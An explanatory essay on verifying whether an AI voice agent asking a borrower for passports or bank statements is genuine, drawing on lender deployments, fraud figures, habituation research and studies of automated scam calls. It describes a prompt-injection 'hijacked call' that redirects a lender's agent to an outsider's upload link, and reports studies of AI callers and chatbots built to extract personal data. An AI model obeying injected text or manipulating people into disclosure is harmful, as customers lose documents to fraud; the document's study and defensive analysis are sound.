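# Verifying that an AI agent asking for sensitive documents is legitimate

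## The request and what would make it legitimate

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can hold a conversation and take actions, such as calling a customer and requesting a file. Lenders and other firms have begun using agents to deal with customers, and some of the documents these firms need are sensitive, including passports, payslips, tax returns and bank statements. Criminals can use the same kind of software to make the same requests. They have long tricked people into giving up information by message (phishing) and voice call (vishing), and an agent lets them do it in fluent conversation with many people at once. Verifying a request means finding out who is making it and whether they have a legitimate reason to ask, before sending any documents.

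A borrower with a mortgage gets a phone call from a synthetic voice that introduces itself as her lender's virtual assistant. It says her file is incomplete, asks for a photo of her passport and her last two bank statements, and offers to text her an upload link. She does have a loan with that lender, and lenders do ask for such documents, but a genuine call and a fraudulent one can sound exactly alike. The lender may well be the agent's operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, directly or through a vendor, and answers for it. Or the caller may be an impostor agent, one that falsely claims to act for an organisation the customer trusts, and the incomplete file may be a pretext, a cover story that makes a fraudulent request seem reasonable.

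### How plausible the call is

In August 2026 New American Funding, a US mortgage lender, agreed to use voice agents from the start-up Kastle in originations (making new loans) and servicing (handling existing ones). Servicing covers more than 281,000 customers and $73 billion in outstanding loans, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New American Funding Extends AI Push To Borrower Calls* (2026). Kastle designs its agents to conduct entire calls and complete multistep tasks under procedures the lender defines. The lender did not disclose which transactions the agents would handle or when they would start, so a customer who got the call above could not have checked it against a public description of the agents' duties.

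Other lenders are also adopting AI agents. Lee (2026), in *Carrington's $200B in servicing goes AI-native with Kastle deal*, reported in July that Carrington, another mortgage servicer, will use Kastle's agents in its contact centres, either on their own or to assist staff. A month earlier, PennyMac adopted voice agents through a partnership with Amazon (Lee, 2026, *PennyMac jumps on voice agents with Amazon partnership*). The online lender Better has a voice agent named Betsy that checks eligibility, discusses pricing and walks borrowers through locking in a rate, according to PYMNTS's *Better.com’s AI Agent Resolved 35% of Mortgage Calls Alone*.

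It is harder to establish whether any of these agents collects documents. Mann Publications' *Newswire Agents of Tech* lists "collect and verify outstanding application data" among Betsy's tasks, which might or might not include collecting a passport. No lender appears to have publicly confirmed that its voice agent asks for identity documents or bank statements. American Banker's *Huntington, Live Oak to invest in, deploy gen AI-based lending* describes the nearest confirmed case, which works by email. Small-business applicants at Bankwell, a community bank in Connecticut, upload their loan documents to a portal built by the software firm Casca, and Casca's AI assistant, Sarah, writes the emails that guide them through the application. American Banker's *How AI is quickly overhauling one segment of SBA lending* reports that Live Oak, a larger bank, already lends through Casca's platform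 and that Celtic Bank is joining.

Vendors, however, sell almost exactly the call in the example. Simba Voice's *Voice AI for Mortgage and Lending* advertises an agent that phones the borrower after she applies and asks for two pay stubs, two months of bank statements and two years of tax returns. On its launch page at the investment firm Y Combinator, a start-up promises an agent that "does not give up until he has all the documents he needs". In *Your mortgage likely cost $11,500 to originate*, Green (2025), a Salesforce executive, lists collecting bank statements and pay stubs among the rote work that agents can take over. These are sales claims, so they show only what is on offer, but the commercial appeal is easy to see. In American Banker's *Bankwell Bank pilots generative AI in small-business lending*, Casca's chief executive, Lukas Haffer, complained of the emails needed to remind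 someone about a missing tax return. He later credited the software with lifting Bankwell's conversion rate from below 10% to as high as 81%.

AI agents already make large numbers of sales calls, where no documents are at stake. The vendor Flair says its agents placed 318,000 calls for West Capital Lending in May 2026 and reached about 11,400 borrowers (Wolak, 2026, *Flair says AI improved lead conversion in West Capital Lending deployment*). That is about 28 calls for every borrower reached, which would be hard to justify with paid staff. Dave Grannan, who runs the voice-agent firm Marr Labs, says in National Mortgage News' *Agentic AI is turning into the next big mortgage trend* that a lender can turn on 1,000 agents for an hour and then turn them off. A criminal could use agents in much the same way.

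It doesn't help much either that legitimate agents disclose that they are AI. Grannan says that Marr's agents always do, but that people often forget it or never take it in. Even a borrower who does take it in learns only that she is talking to software, which would be equally true of an impostor. It can also be unclear on a legitimate call which company is behind the agent. National Mortgage Professional's *Better.com Unveils Betsy, The First Voice-Based AI Loan Assistant* describes a demonstration in which Betsy introduces itself as "a virtual assistant with Better Mortgage, a trusted partner of LendingTree". The customer had shown interest in a loan on LendingTree and may never have contacted Better Mortgage.

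### Why documents differ from passwords

Most public advice about impersonation was developed to protect passwords and money, and it relies on the fact that real companies rarely call to ask for a password. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) makes the same point about usernames, passwords and one-time passcodes. The request itself reveals the fraud, whoever seems to be making it. In June 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) joined banks and technology companies in a "Never Ever" campaign, which applies the same idea by listing actions that governments and businesses will never take.

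A request for documents doesn't by itself expose an impostor, because a mortgage lender really does need bank statements. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Is Your Bank Actually Calling?* advises people never to share personal or financial information with anyone they did not contact first. Following this rule would block impostors, but it would also block every genuine agent that makes the kind of outbound call Simba Voice advertises, so a lender that adopts such an agent is asking its customers to break the rule. If these calls become routine, customers may stop questioning them (psychologists call this habituation).

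The damage also lasts longer. After an account takeover, the FBI advises victims to start by calling the bank and resetting every exposed password, which makes the stolen passwords useless. A photo of a passport can't be cancelled in the same way. The holder can report the passport and get a new one with a new number, but the old image still shows her real name, face and date of birth, and a firm that only looks at the image may accept it years later. Bank statements are worse in one respect, because the transactions they record can't be changed. They show where her salary comes from, whom she pays and when, and a scammer can use these details to make the next pretext convincing.

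Criminals know these files are valuable. The Identity Theft Resource Center describes impostors who pose as a bank, move the victim to a video call with a fake police officer, and press for a Social Security number, bank details and a driver's licence. With the ID, they can open new loans in the victim's name or build a synthetic identity, an invented person assembled from real and made-up details. A voice agent asking for a missing document would not need the video call or the fake police officer.

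### What the fraud figures cover

Impersonation is the most common kind of fraud that Americans report. In 2025, the FTC received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams, and people reported losing $3.5 billion to them, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Scammers posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion of that, up from $866 million in 2024, and those posing as banks took the most.

Losses in Britain to criminals who pose as a bank, the police or another organisation fell by 12% in 2025, and cases fell by 11%, according to Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion*. The figures come from the trade body UK Finance (2026), which compiles them from reports by its member banks and card firms. They cover victims who transferred money to a supposed "safe account", so someone who sent a passport scan but no money would not be included.

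For AI the best official source is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Complainants mentioned AI in 22,364 cases, with losses of $893,346,472. That is about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost across all complaints, and most of it has little to do with the borrower's call:

| AI-related complaints, 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
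| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Identity theft | 460 | $1.6 million |
| All categories | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

Investment scams make up 71% of the money. The three categories closest to a fraudulent document request come to about 2%.

The true figure is surely higher, but no one knows by how much. The FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise that AI was involved, and a victim of a good voice agent might not either. The AI label also covers cloned voices, fake celebrity videos and machine-written chat, with no separate count for agents that conduct the whole conversation. And the loss from a stolen document usually comes months later, when someone borrows in the owner's name, and by then she may not know which call led to it. So the figures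 show that bank impersonation is a large business, but not whether impostor agents are already collecting documents.

### Five questions inside one word

When the borrower wonders whether the call is legitimate, she is asking several questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

1. The organisation question: which organisation is asking?
2. The agent question: does this agent act for that organisation?
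3. The request question: did the organisation authorise the agent to make this particular request?
4. The entitlement question: may the organisation have these documents?
5. The integrity question: has anyone tampered with the agent?

An AI agent's request for a passport and bank statements can be illegitimate even when the agent really belongs to the lender it names, as four versions of the call show. In the genuine call, the lender's agent asks for both documents because the lender needs them for a task it is really carrying out. In the impostor call, a criminal's agent uses the lender's name. In the overreaching call, the lender's agent follows the lender's script, but the task, such as a review of the monthly payment, requires only the bank statements, and someone added the passport because it might be useful. In the hijacked call, an outsider has planted text in something the lender's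 agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection, and the agent now gives out an upload link that leads to the outsider's server.

| | Genuine call | Impostor call | Overreaching call | Hijacked call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation | The lender | A criminal | The lender | The lender |
| Agent acts for the lender? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lender authorised the request? | Yes | No | Yes | The documents, but not the link |
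| Entitled to the documents? | Yes | No | To the statements only | The lender is, the outsider is not |
| Tampering? | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the impostor call fails on the organisation question, so even a perfect system for identifying callers would stop just one of the three bad calls, while making the borrower feel safer. The impostor's agent, in the last row, works properly and does what its operator wants. It would therefore pass a test for tampering, which is worth running only once the borrower knows whose agent it is.

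The request and entitlement questions are the easiest pair to confuse. A lender can authorise its agent to ask for something the lender has no right to, as in the overreaching call. A lender can also be entitled to a passport copy without having told this agent to collect one, and a mistake in a script would be enough to make the agent ask anyway. National Mortgage Professional points out that one misconfigured instruction could repeat the same error across many borrower contacts, where a human call centre would make its mistakes one at a time.

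If the call comes from a vendor's software, such as Kastle's, the agent acts for the lender only because the lender has delegated some of its authority to the vendor. The limits of that authority matter as much as the authority itself. Kastle announced in April 2026 that its agents could connect directly to MSP, a widely used mortgage-servicing system, to retrieve loan information, process payments and carry out collections work. Such an agent can quote the borrower's loan balance, but this doesn't prove the request is legitimate, because a hijacked agent or an impostor with stolen records could quote it too. Attackers have already obtained customer information from Mr. Cooper, a large US mortgage servicer, by exploiting weak authentication.

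### Signatures and certificates

Authentication means proving that a party is who it claims to be. Authorisation is permission to do a particular thing, which proof of identity alone does not give. A bank clerk's staff badge authenticates the clerk but does not permit the clerk to browse a neighbour's account. In the borrower's case, the organisation question is about authentication and the request question is about authorisation. Most technical ways of answering either question rely on digital signatures. A digital signature is a value made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

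A toy version of RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, fits on a few lines. The lender publishes two numbers, 33 and 3, as its public key and keeps a third number, 7, secret. It wants to sign the request "two bank statements, upload in our app". Software first boils the text down to a short number with a hash function, a public recipe that gives an unrelated result if even one letter changes. Suppose the result is 4. The lender raises 4 to the power of its secret number and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

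4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

The borrower's app receives the text and the signature. It raises the signature to the power 3, using only the public numbers:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back 4.

The app hashes the text, also gets 4, and accepts. Suppose someone adds "and a passport photo" on the way, and the longer text hashes to 5. The signature still gives 4, so the app rejects the request. To sign the altered text, the attacker would need the secret 7. Finding it is easy with a number as small as 33, because 33 is 3 × 11 and anyone who knows the two factors can calculate the secret. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, chosen so that factoring them is impractical, and real schemes add further safeguards.

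So far the app has confirmed only that the holder of the secret key signed this text, not who that holder is. An impostor can easily generate a key pair, claim it is the lender's, and produce valid signatures with it. To guard against this, the app uses a certificate, which is a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular named party. It is signed by a certificate authority, a body whose job is to check such claims before signing them. (A certificate is one kind of credential, the general term for a signed statement about a party that another party can check.) The app comes with the public keys of a few authorities that its makers trust. It checks the authority's signature on the certificate and makes sure the certificate has not expired or been revoked, meaning cancelled before its expiry date. If these checks pass, it uses the public key in the certificate to check the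 lender's signature on the request.

This protection is only as reliable as the authority's own checks. The borrower learns only what the authority verified, which may be a company's legal name or just that the applicant controls a certain web address. If it checks only the address, a criminal who registers a lookalike address can get a valid certificate for it. A signed request also stays valid when someone else copies and resends it, so well-designed systems have the app send a fresh random number each time and require the signature to cover that too. The borrower can't check any of this by ear, so software has to do it for her, on her phone, in the telephone network or in the lender's app.

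If the software is there and the request arrives with a valid signature under the lender's certificate, that answers the organisation question. The signature can also answer the agent and request questions if the signed text names the agent, the documents and the place to send them, and if the lender signed it after deciding to make the request. In many systems, it would be more convenient to let the agent hold the key and sign each request itself. In the hijacked call, the agent would then sign the outsider's upload link, and the borrower's app would accept it. The overreaching request would pass either way, because the lender did decide to ask for the passport.

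## How routine requests from AI agents could make fraud easier

If the borrower's lender never phoned to ask for documents, she could treat every such call as a fraud and hang up. The worry about AI agents is that they will make this simple rule useless. The argument has four premises:

1. Genuine agents will ask customers for documents often.
2. Once genuine requests are frequent, the request itself no longer works as a warning sign.
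3. Impostors can copy the request cheaply.
4. Customers cannot tell the copy from the real thing.

If all four premises are true, impostors should get more documents out of the average customer than they do now, even if every genuine agent behaves perfectly. The argument needs all four. For instance, if customers could hear the difference between genuine agents and impostors, it wouldn't matter much how often genuine agents called. Experiments with AI callers and chatbots provide some evidence on whether customers can. The premises about frequency and warning signs come first because they concern what genuine lenders do and what their customers get used to, however good the impostors are.

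### How often genuine agents will ask

Requests for sensitive documents seem to be rare at present. In 2025 one Australian bank told Information Age, a technology magazine, that it refreshes customers' identity details every five years, or more often in some cases. At that rate, someone with accounts at five banks would get about one request a year. A mortgage application brings a burst of requests for payslips, bank statements and tax returns, but most people seldom apply for one.

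Agents could increase the number of document requests borrowers receive, because they make follow-up calls cheap. Wolak reports that Flair's 318,000 sales calls in May led to 1,788 handoffs from the agent to a human, or one for about every 178 calls. A lender that can afford that many calls has little reason to stop at one reminder about a missing bank statement. Servicers that adopt agents will have more occasions to request documents, because they deal with the same borrowers for years. Lee puts Carrington's servicing business alone at $200 billion.

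Firms also seem to want more identity checks. In a TELUS Digital survey cited by Information Age, 60% of Australian businesses said they would spend more on "know your customer" checks, the identity checks that financial firms must make. But more checks may not mean more document requests. National Australia Bank recently followed two competitors in letting customers verify themselves with a selfie, which might replace some document requests or add to them. The first premise is still a forecast, though a plausible one, because no lender has yet been confirmed to use voice agents this way.

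### When the request stops being a warning

European anti-fraud advice, like American advice, conflicts with genuine requests for documents. *Online financial frauds and scams in an Artificial Intelligence world* (2025), published by the European Securities and Markets Authority with the EU's banking and insurance authorities, tells consumers never to share personal or banking information. Its warning signs include four that a genuine call from the borrower's lender could show: an unexpected call from an unknown number, a request for personal information, a request to click on a link, and a voice that sounds robotic or too fluent.

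Some banks already send genuine messages that look like fraud. Information Age describes an email with the subject line "Verify your details", which told a bank's customers to upload a driving licence, passport, Medicare card or birth certificate "to better protect your account". It looked much like phishing because these customers had already proved their identity when they opened their accounts. Australian law against money laundering requires banks to verify their customers, sometimes more than once, and the regulator, AUSTRAC, takes firms to court for failing to comply. The banks that spoke to the magazine still advised customers to be suspicious of incoming emails.

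A customer who followed ESMA's rule literally would refuse a check that her bank has to make. If she complied, she would learn that an unexpected demand for her passport can be real, and she would have less reason to doubt the next one. This illustrates the second premise, although the request came by email rather than from an agent. The case shows that genuine requests can contradict anti-fraud advice, but not how much less cautious customers become as a result.

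A little evidence suggests that an unusual request puts people on guard. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), 115 students and staff dealt with a set of emails that included four phishing attempts. The one asking for credit card details fooled 30% of them, while the one asking for a university login fooled 82%. Universities often ask for logins but rarely email people for a card number, so the gap fits the second premise. But the researchers only noticed it in passing, and the emails differed in other ways too.

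Frequent genuine requests could make fraud easier in three ways. Habituated customers stop paying attention to requests because they have received many without being harmed. A fraudulent request can deceive even an attentive customer if its pretext matches what she expects. Customers could also miss fraud more often if it became a smaller share of all requests, because people tend to miss things that rarely occur (the prevalence effect).

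### Habituation

The best evidence on habituation comes from security warnings on screens. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues first scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while repeatedly showing them the same warnings. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell with repetition. The average number of points where people's eyes came to rest on the image also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

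In a three-week field experiment, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before starting, each student passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as letting an app charge purchases to a credit card. They saw just under five permission warnings per weekday. At the start they rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission, but after three weeks they rejected only 64%. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

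The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. Afterwards they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.03 out of 7, against 1.97 for the harmless ones. They may have become less careful partly because they noticed that nothing bad ever happened (the apps were in fact safe) and sensibly relaxed, but that doesn't easily explain why changing the look of the warning kept more of them careful.

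Customers would often be seeing an impostor's request for the first time, so it matters whether habituation to one message carries over to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 people online. Participants sorted pictures and, after each one, had to dismiss a routine notice about their score. Some saw a security warning before any notice, and others saw it after 14 notices. When the warning closely resembled the notices, about 25% of the first group clicked through it, compared with about 46% of the second (odds ratio 2.60). A somewhat less similar warning showed a smaller and less certain rise, and two that looked quite different showed none. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the rise, because people reacted to a picture of a yellow duck about as quickly after 14 notices as after none.

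Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) found something similar on a much larger scale. In an experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, people accepted a consent dialog more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement, which most computer users have learned to click past. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a journal article with the same title as the Batman study, reports three more experiments on this carry-over and adds that it may occur even when people can consciously tell a warning from a routine notice. If that is also true of calls, a customer who could pick out an impostor when asked to try might still miss one when not looking for one.

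No published study appears to have measured habituation to document requests from AI agents. The closest, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents' makers released updates during the period, so approvals may have risen because the code improved. The study had no direct measure of code quality and could not rule this out.

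Other research concerns people who supervise their own AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests can cause "privacy fatigue", which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that users may keep approving requests out of habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Customers might be more alert when dealing with a lender's agent, because it works for the lender and not for them. Research on what people disclose to AI over repeated conversations has barely begun. *Tailored to you* (2026) is one of the first controlled studies, but it concerns personalised assistants, not requests for documents.

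### A pretext that fits

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to rate how hard a phishing email is to detect. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains the scale to people who run phishing drills for employees. The rater first counts the cues that might reveal the email as phishing. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, generic greetings and requests for sensitive information. The rater then scores "premise alignment", or how closely the email's story matches the recipient's work and circumstances.

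The rater scores each of the five elements of premise alignment with an even number from 0 to 8, then adds four of the scores and subtracts the fifth, which reflects any training or warnings the recipient has had. Totals can range from −8 to 32. A total of 10 or less counts as weak alignment, 11 to 17 as medium, and 18 or more as strong.

NIST designed the scale for workplace email, but the same reasoning applies to the borrower's call. The scores in this table are invented. They rate an impostor's request for bank statements before and after her lender's own agents start making such calls:

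| Element | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resembles a familiar process | 2 | 8 |
| Is relevant to the recipient | 6 | 6 |
| Fits current events | 2 | 2 |
| Raises concern about not complying | 4 | 4 |
| Training and warnings (subtracted) | 6 | 6 |
| **Premise alignment** | **8 (weak)** | **14 (medium)** |

Changing only the first element is enough to move a polished request with no more than eight cues from "moderately difficult" to "very difficult" to detect. The score for past warnings would probably fall too, because the lender's own calls now contradict them. If it dropped from 6 to 2, alignment would rise to 18, which counts as strong. A borrower who listened carefully could still find the story reasonable, having heard the same one in a genuine call last month.

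The evidence behind the scale is suggestive but not very strong. Slides from NIST show click rates from 3.2% to 49.3% and describe the user's context, including whether the email fits expectations, as the key to the difference. But phishing emails vary in many ways at once, so these figures can't isolate the effect of context. On a conference poster, Dawkins and Jacobs (2023) noted that the method was still at an early stage and that no one had yet evaluated its wider use. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, the most successful of the four phishing emails seemed to come from a known sender and fooled 88%. This result also fits the explanation that context matters, but it can't isolate the effect of context either.

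### Fraud as a smaller share of requests

People are worse at catching things that seldom appear, and *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) showed that this holds for malicious email. Participants did a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails and sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks), and an individual attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy declined logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount. People in the 20% condition also had far more practice at spotting attacks, which may account for part of the difference.

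When automatic filters remove most attacks, people get worse at catching the rest, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". Genuine agents could have a similar effect by adding many harmless requests, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

### How fraud can become rarer and do more harm

To illustrate how these effects could combine, suppose a customer now gets one genuine and two fraudulent requests for documents a year, and complies with 10% of the fraudulent ones. Suppose that after lenders adopt agents, she gets 20 genuine and four fraudulent requests a year, and complies with 50% of the fraudulent ones.

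The chance that a given request is fraudulent:

- Before: 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3
- After: 4 / (20 + 4) = 1/6

The number of successful frauds per customer per year:

- Before: 2 × 0.10 = 0.2
- After: 4 × 0.50 = 2

A lender could truthfully tell this customer that any one request is now much more likely to be genuine, even though she would lose documents to impostors ten times as often as before.

The 20 genuine requests don't appear in the second calculation at all. They do harm only if they make customers more willing to comply with fraudulent ones, or if they encourage criminals to try more often. In this example, higher compliance multiplies the successful frauds by five and the extra attempts multiply them by two. So compliance drives the result, and it is also the number with the least evidence behind it. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

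| Fraudulent requests a year | Compliance with fraud | Successful frauds a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.08 |

With four attempts a year, the break-even compliance rate is 5%. Below that, customers would be safer than before, despite facing twice as many attempts.

An app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues suggests that a jump in compliance from 10% to 50% may be too large. Students wrongly accepted 13% of risky apps at the start. By the end, they accepted 45% if the warnings always looked the same and 24% if the warnings varied, or about 3.5 and 1.8 times the starting rate. If the customer's 10% compliance rose by the same factors, it would reach about 35% or 18%, and four attempts a year would produce about 1.4 or 0.7 successful frauds. Both are well short of 2, but still several times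 the original 0.2. The comparison is loose because the students saw warnings nearly every day.

The prevalence effect gives the assumption less support. The highest attack rate that Sawyer and Hancock tested was 20%, which is close to one in six, so their results don't show much about what happens when the rate falls from two in three to one in six. The results would be more relevant if customers grouped document requests with the other messages they get from banks, most of which are harmless.

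The calculation also counts every success equally, but a customer who has already sent her passport to one impostor probably loses less by sending it to a second.

### Whether customers could learn a safe routine

Repeated requests could also help customers spot fraud if every genuine request arrived in one protected place, such as the lender's own app. Customers would learn to expect requests there, and a phone call with a texted upload link would seem stranger than it does now. Research on warnings supports this. In the Batman experiment, habituation did not carry over to warnings that looked very different from the routine notices, and the 2025 article found that a distinct appearance or a distinct way of responding reduces the carry-over. With 20 requests a year reinforcing the safe routine, compliance with fraud might well fall below 5%.

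This is a good objection, but it depends on the word "every". Even Bankwell's single upload portal, which is close to the ideal, relies on an AI assistant's emails to guide applicants through it, and an impostor could send a similar email that links to a copy of the portal. Most people also deal with several financial firms. If one of them texts upload links, its customers learn that such links can be genuine, and an impostor can exploit this while posing as any of the others. So the second premise is too broad, because frequent requests are dangerous mainly when they arrive by many different routes.

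It is also uncertain how far evidence from warnings and email applies to document requests. Habituation might never build up at twenty requests a year, or about one every 18 days, since students' caution in the app-store experiment partly recovered after a single day without warnings. Sending a passport also takes more effort than dismissing a warning, and having to find, photograph and upload it gives the customer time for second thoughts. However, an agent can answer her doubts and call back the next day, which a warning box can't do.

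These doubts apply less to the fitting pretext, which can work even when people are paying attention and requests don't come daily. A borrower can easily remember for a month that her lender's agent called about a missing bank statement and that all was well. If routine requests do make fraud easier, it is probably mainly because they make the impostor's story believable. This affects the choice of remedy. Constantly changing the look of a warning helped the students in the app store, but if a lender constantly changed how it asked for documents, its customers would find it harder to notice a request that was out of place.

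A lender could test whether routine requests make fraud easier. It could randomly assign customers to receive either frequent or rare requests, send both groups a harmless imitation of a fraudulent request some months later, and compare how many complied. No lender appears to have published such a test.

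## Whether people can tell an impostor agent from a genuine one

The argument's remaining premises are that impostors can easily copy a genuine request and that customers cannot tell the difference. Researchers have tested parts of both by building software that asks people for private information and counting how many provide it. No published experiment seems to have sent real customers a mix of genuine and fraudulent document requests and asked them to tell which were which. The evidence comes from related cases, mostly phone scams and chatbots that ask for personal information.

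### What an automated scam call achieves

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a research system that makes scam phone calls with no person on the attacker's end. It combines ordinary commercial services that transcribe the other party's speech, write a reply with a language model, and read the reply aloud.

The researchers paid 240 volunteers to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls in random order, with the company's details on screen. Two callers asked for harmless facts, such as where to deliver a parcel. The third asked for the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number. All the data was fictitious, and the volunteers did not know that the callers were AI or that any of the calls were malicious.

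ViKing got the sensitive item from 124 of the 240 (52%). The volunteers were in four groups of 60, and each group received a stronger warning than the one before:

| Instructions to the volunteers | Phone number | Social Security number | Password | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behave professionally | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 |
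| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 |
| A stronger warning, and news that phone scammers had already attacked the company | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 |

Warnings clearly helped, but a third of the people who heard the strongest one still gave the information away. A general warning about sensitive information hardly changed how often people gave out phone numbers, perhaps because a phone number doesn't feel sensitive. Once the instructions listed direct phone numbers among the things to protect, disclosure fell by more than half. The evidence is weak, with only 20 people in each group, but it suggests that people refuse most readily when a rule names the exact thing the caller wants.

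Questioning the caller worked when the volunteer already knew the answer. One volunteer asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name and ended the call when the agent made one up. When someone asked for a phone number, the agent invented that too, so a borrower who asks an impostor for a callback number may just get another way to reach the impostor.

Role-playing probably inflates these rates, because the volunteers had nothing of their own to lose and were playing secretaries, whose job is to be helpful. Reading out a number is also much quicker than photographing a passport. The successful scam calls lasted 92 seconds on average, and longer calls succeeded slightly less often. Longer calls may give people time to think, or reluctant people may just argue for longer before they refuse.

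### What it costs

Each scam call cost about $0.385 in fees, most of it for the synthetic voice. Dividing by the success rate gives the cost of one success:

- With the weakest warning: 0.385 ÷ (46/60) = $0.50
- With the strongest warning: 0.385 ÷ (20/60) = $1.16

These sums leave out the cost of finding victims, and they assume that everyone answers the phone and stays on the line, as paid volunteers do. But even if the true cost were many times higher, it would be small next to what a criminal could borrow in someone else's name. Flair's sales calls suggest that ordinary businesses already find automated calling cheap enough to use wastefully. The study had no human callers for comparison, so its results don't show whether the software persuades people better or worse than a human would.

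ViKing is now outdated. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, paused noticeably before replying and sometimes talked over people. Its success rates are better evidence of what was already possible in 2024 than of what current agents can do, and its prices are equally dated. Of the four premises, the one that impostors are cheap looks the safest.

### How people respond when they are not playing a role

A much older experiment better shows how people respond to a scam call during a real working day. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues phoned 3,000 staff at Arizona State University without warning in March 2017. A recorded message gave a pretext, asked the listener to press 1 to continue, and then asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. The researchers recorded only whether someone pressed a digit, not which one.

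Of the 256 people who pressed 1, 148 entered something. The researchers subtracted 37 who said in a follow-up survey that they had not believed the call, which left 111 people, or 3.7% of the 3,000, as "possibly tricked". Most calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message must have been much higher. If ViKing's calls succeeded only 3.7% of the time, each success would cost about $10, and somewhat less in practice because calls that reach voicemail are short.

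The caller's claimed identity mattered most. When the caller claimed to be from the tax authority, the call possibly tricked 3 of 600 people, compared with 39 of 600 when the caller claimed to be from the university's payroll office. The phone number may explain part of that gap, because the payroll calls showed a local area code and those tax calls showed a Washington one. But a tax call with a local area code tricked 6 of 300 people, while a payroll call with a local area code tricked 21 of 300. A borrower's relationship with her lender is closer to the payroll case, because she has an account there and the lender has reasons to contact her.

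The survey also asked people who had not believed the call why, and 27 answered. Some version of "they wouldn't make a call like this" came up 16 times, and only one person mentioned the synthetic voice. The group is small and self-selected, but its answers are some of the best evidence available on how people catch a fraudulent call. They mostly relied on what the organisation would or wouldn't do. If a lender starts phoning customers for documents, its customers can no longer use that reason to doubt a fraudulent call.

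Two people doubted a scam payroll call because it asked for too little. They thought a real payroll office would have asked for the whole Social Security number. An impostor who had studied the genuine process would not make that mistake.

Results for email are lower. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 (11%) clicked a link. The rate per email was 12 of 268, or about 4.5%. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. But clicking a link to claim a free coffee commits a person to far less than uploading a passport, so the 11% isn't an estimate of how many would send documents.

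### Chatbots that ask for personal facts

ViKing's callers tried to get one item and then hung up. A longer conversation gives an agent more ways to make a question seem natural. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these in a randomised trial, in which 502 people each had a text chat with one of 12 chatbots. Some were ordinary assistants. The rest tried to collect personal data in one of three styles: asking outright, helping with the user's problem before asking, or offering sympathy and stories about other people's experiences along with the help.

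All three data-seeking styles drew out more personal information than the ordinary assistant did. The two less sympathetic styles collected the most, but people rated these chatbots as riskier, and one person reported feeling "like I was being interrogated". The sympathetic chatbots collected less than these, but people trusted them about as much as the ordinary assistant. They also seem to have received more truthful answers. The researchers identified 40 people who had given false details, of whom only 4 had talked to a sympathetic chatbot and 33 to one of the other two styles.

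In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, more than 90% of people disclosed something personal to each of the two most successful of the nine data-seeking chatbot versions (39 of 40 and 40 of 43). Only 12 of 50 people (24%) filled in any of an optional form that asked for similar details. But those 50 were recruited separately, so people were not randomly assigned to the form or a chatbot. The form also had a button for continuing without giving any data, whereas a chatbot's question has no such button and ignoring it feels rude. Some of the difference may therefore come from the form being easier to refuse, though an impostor agent's questions would also be harder to refuse than a form.

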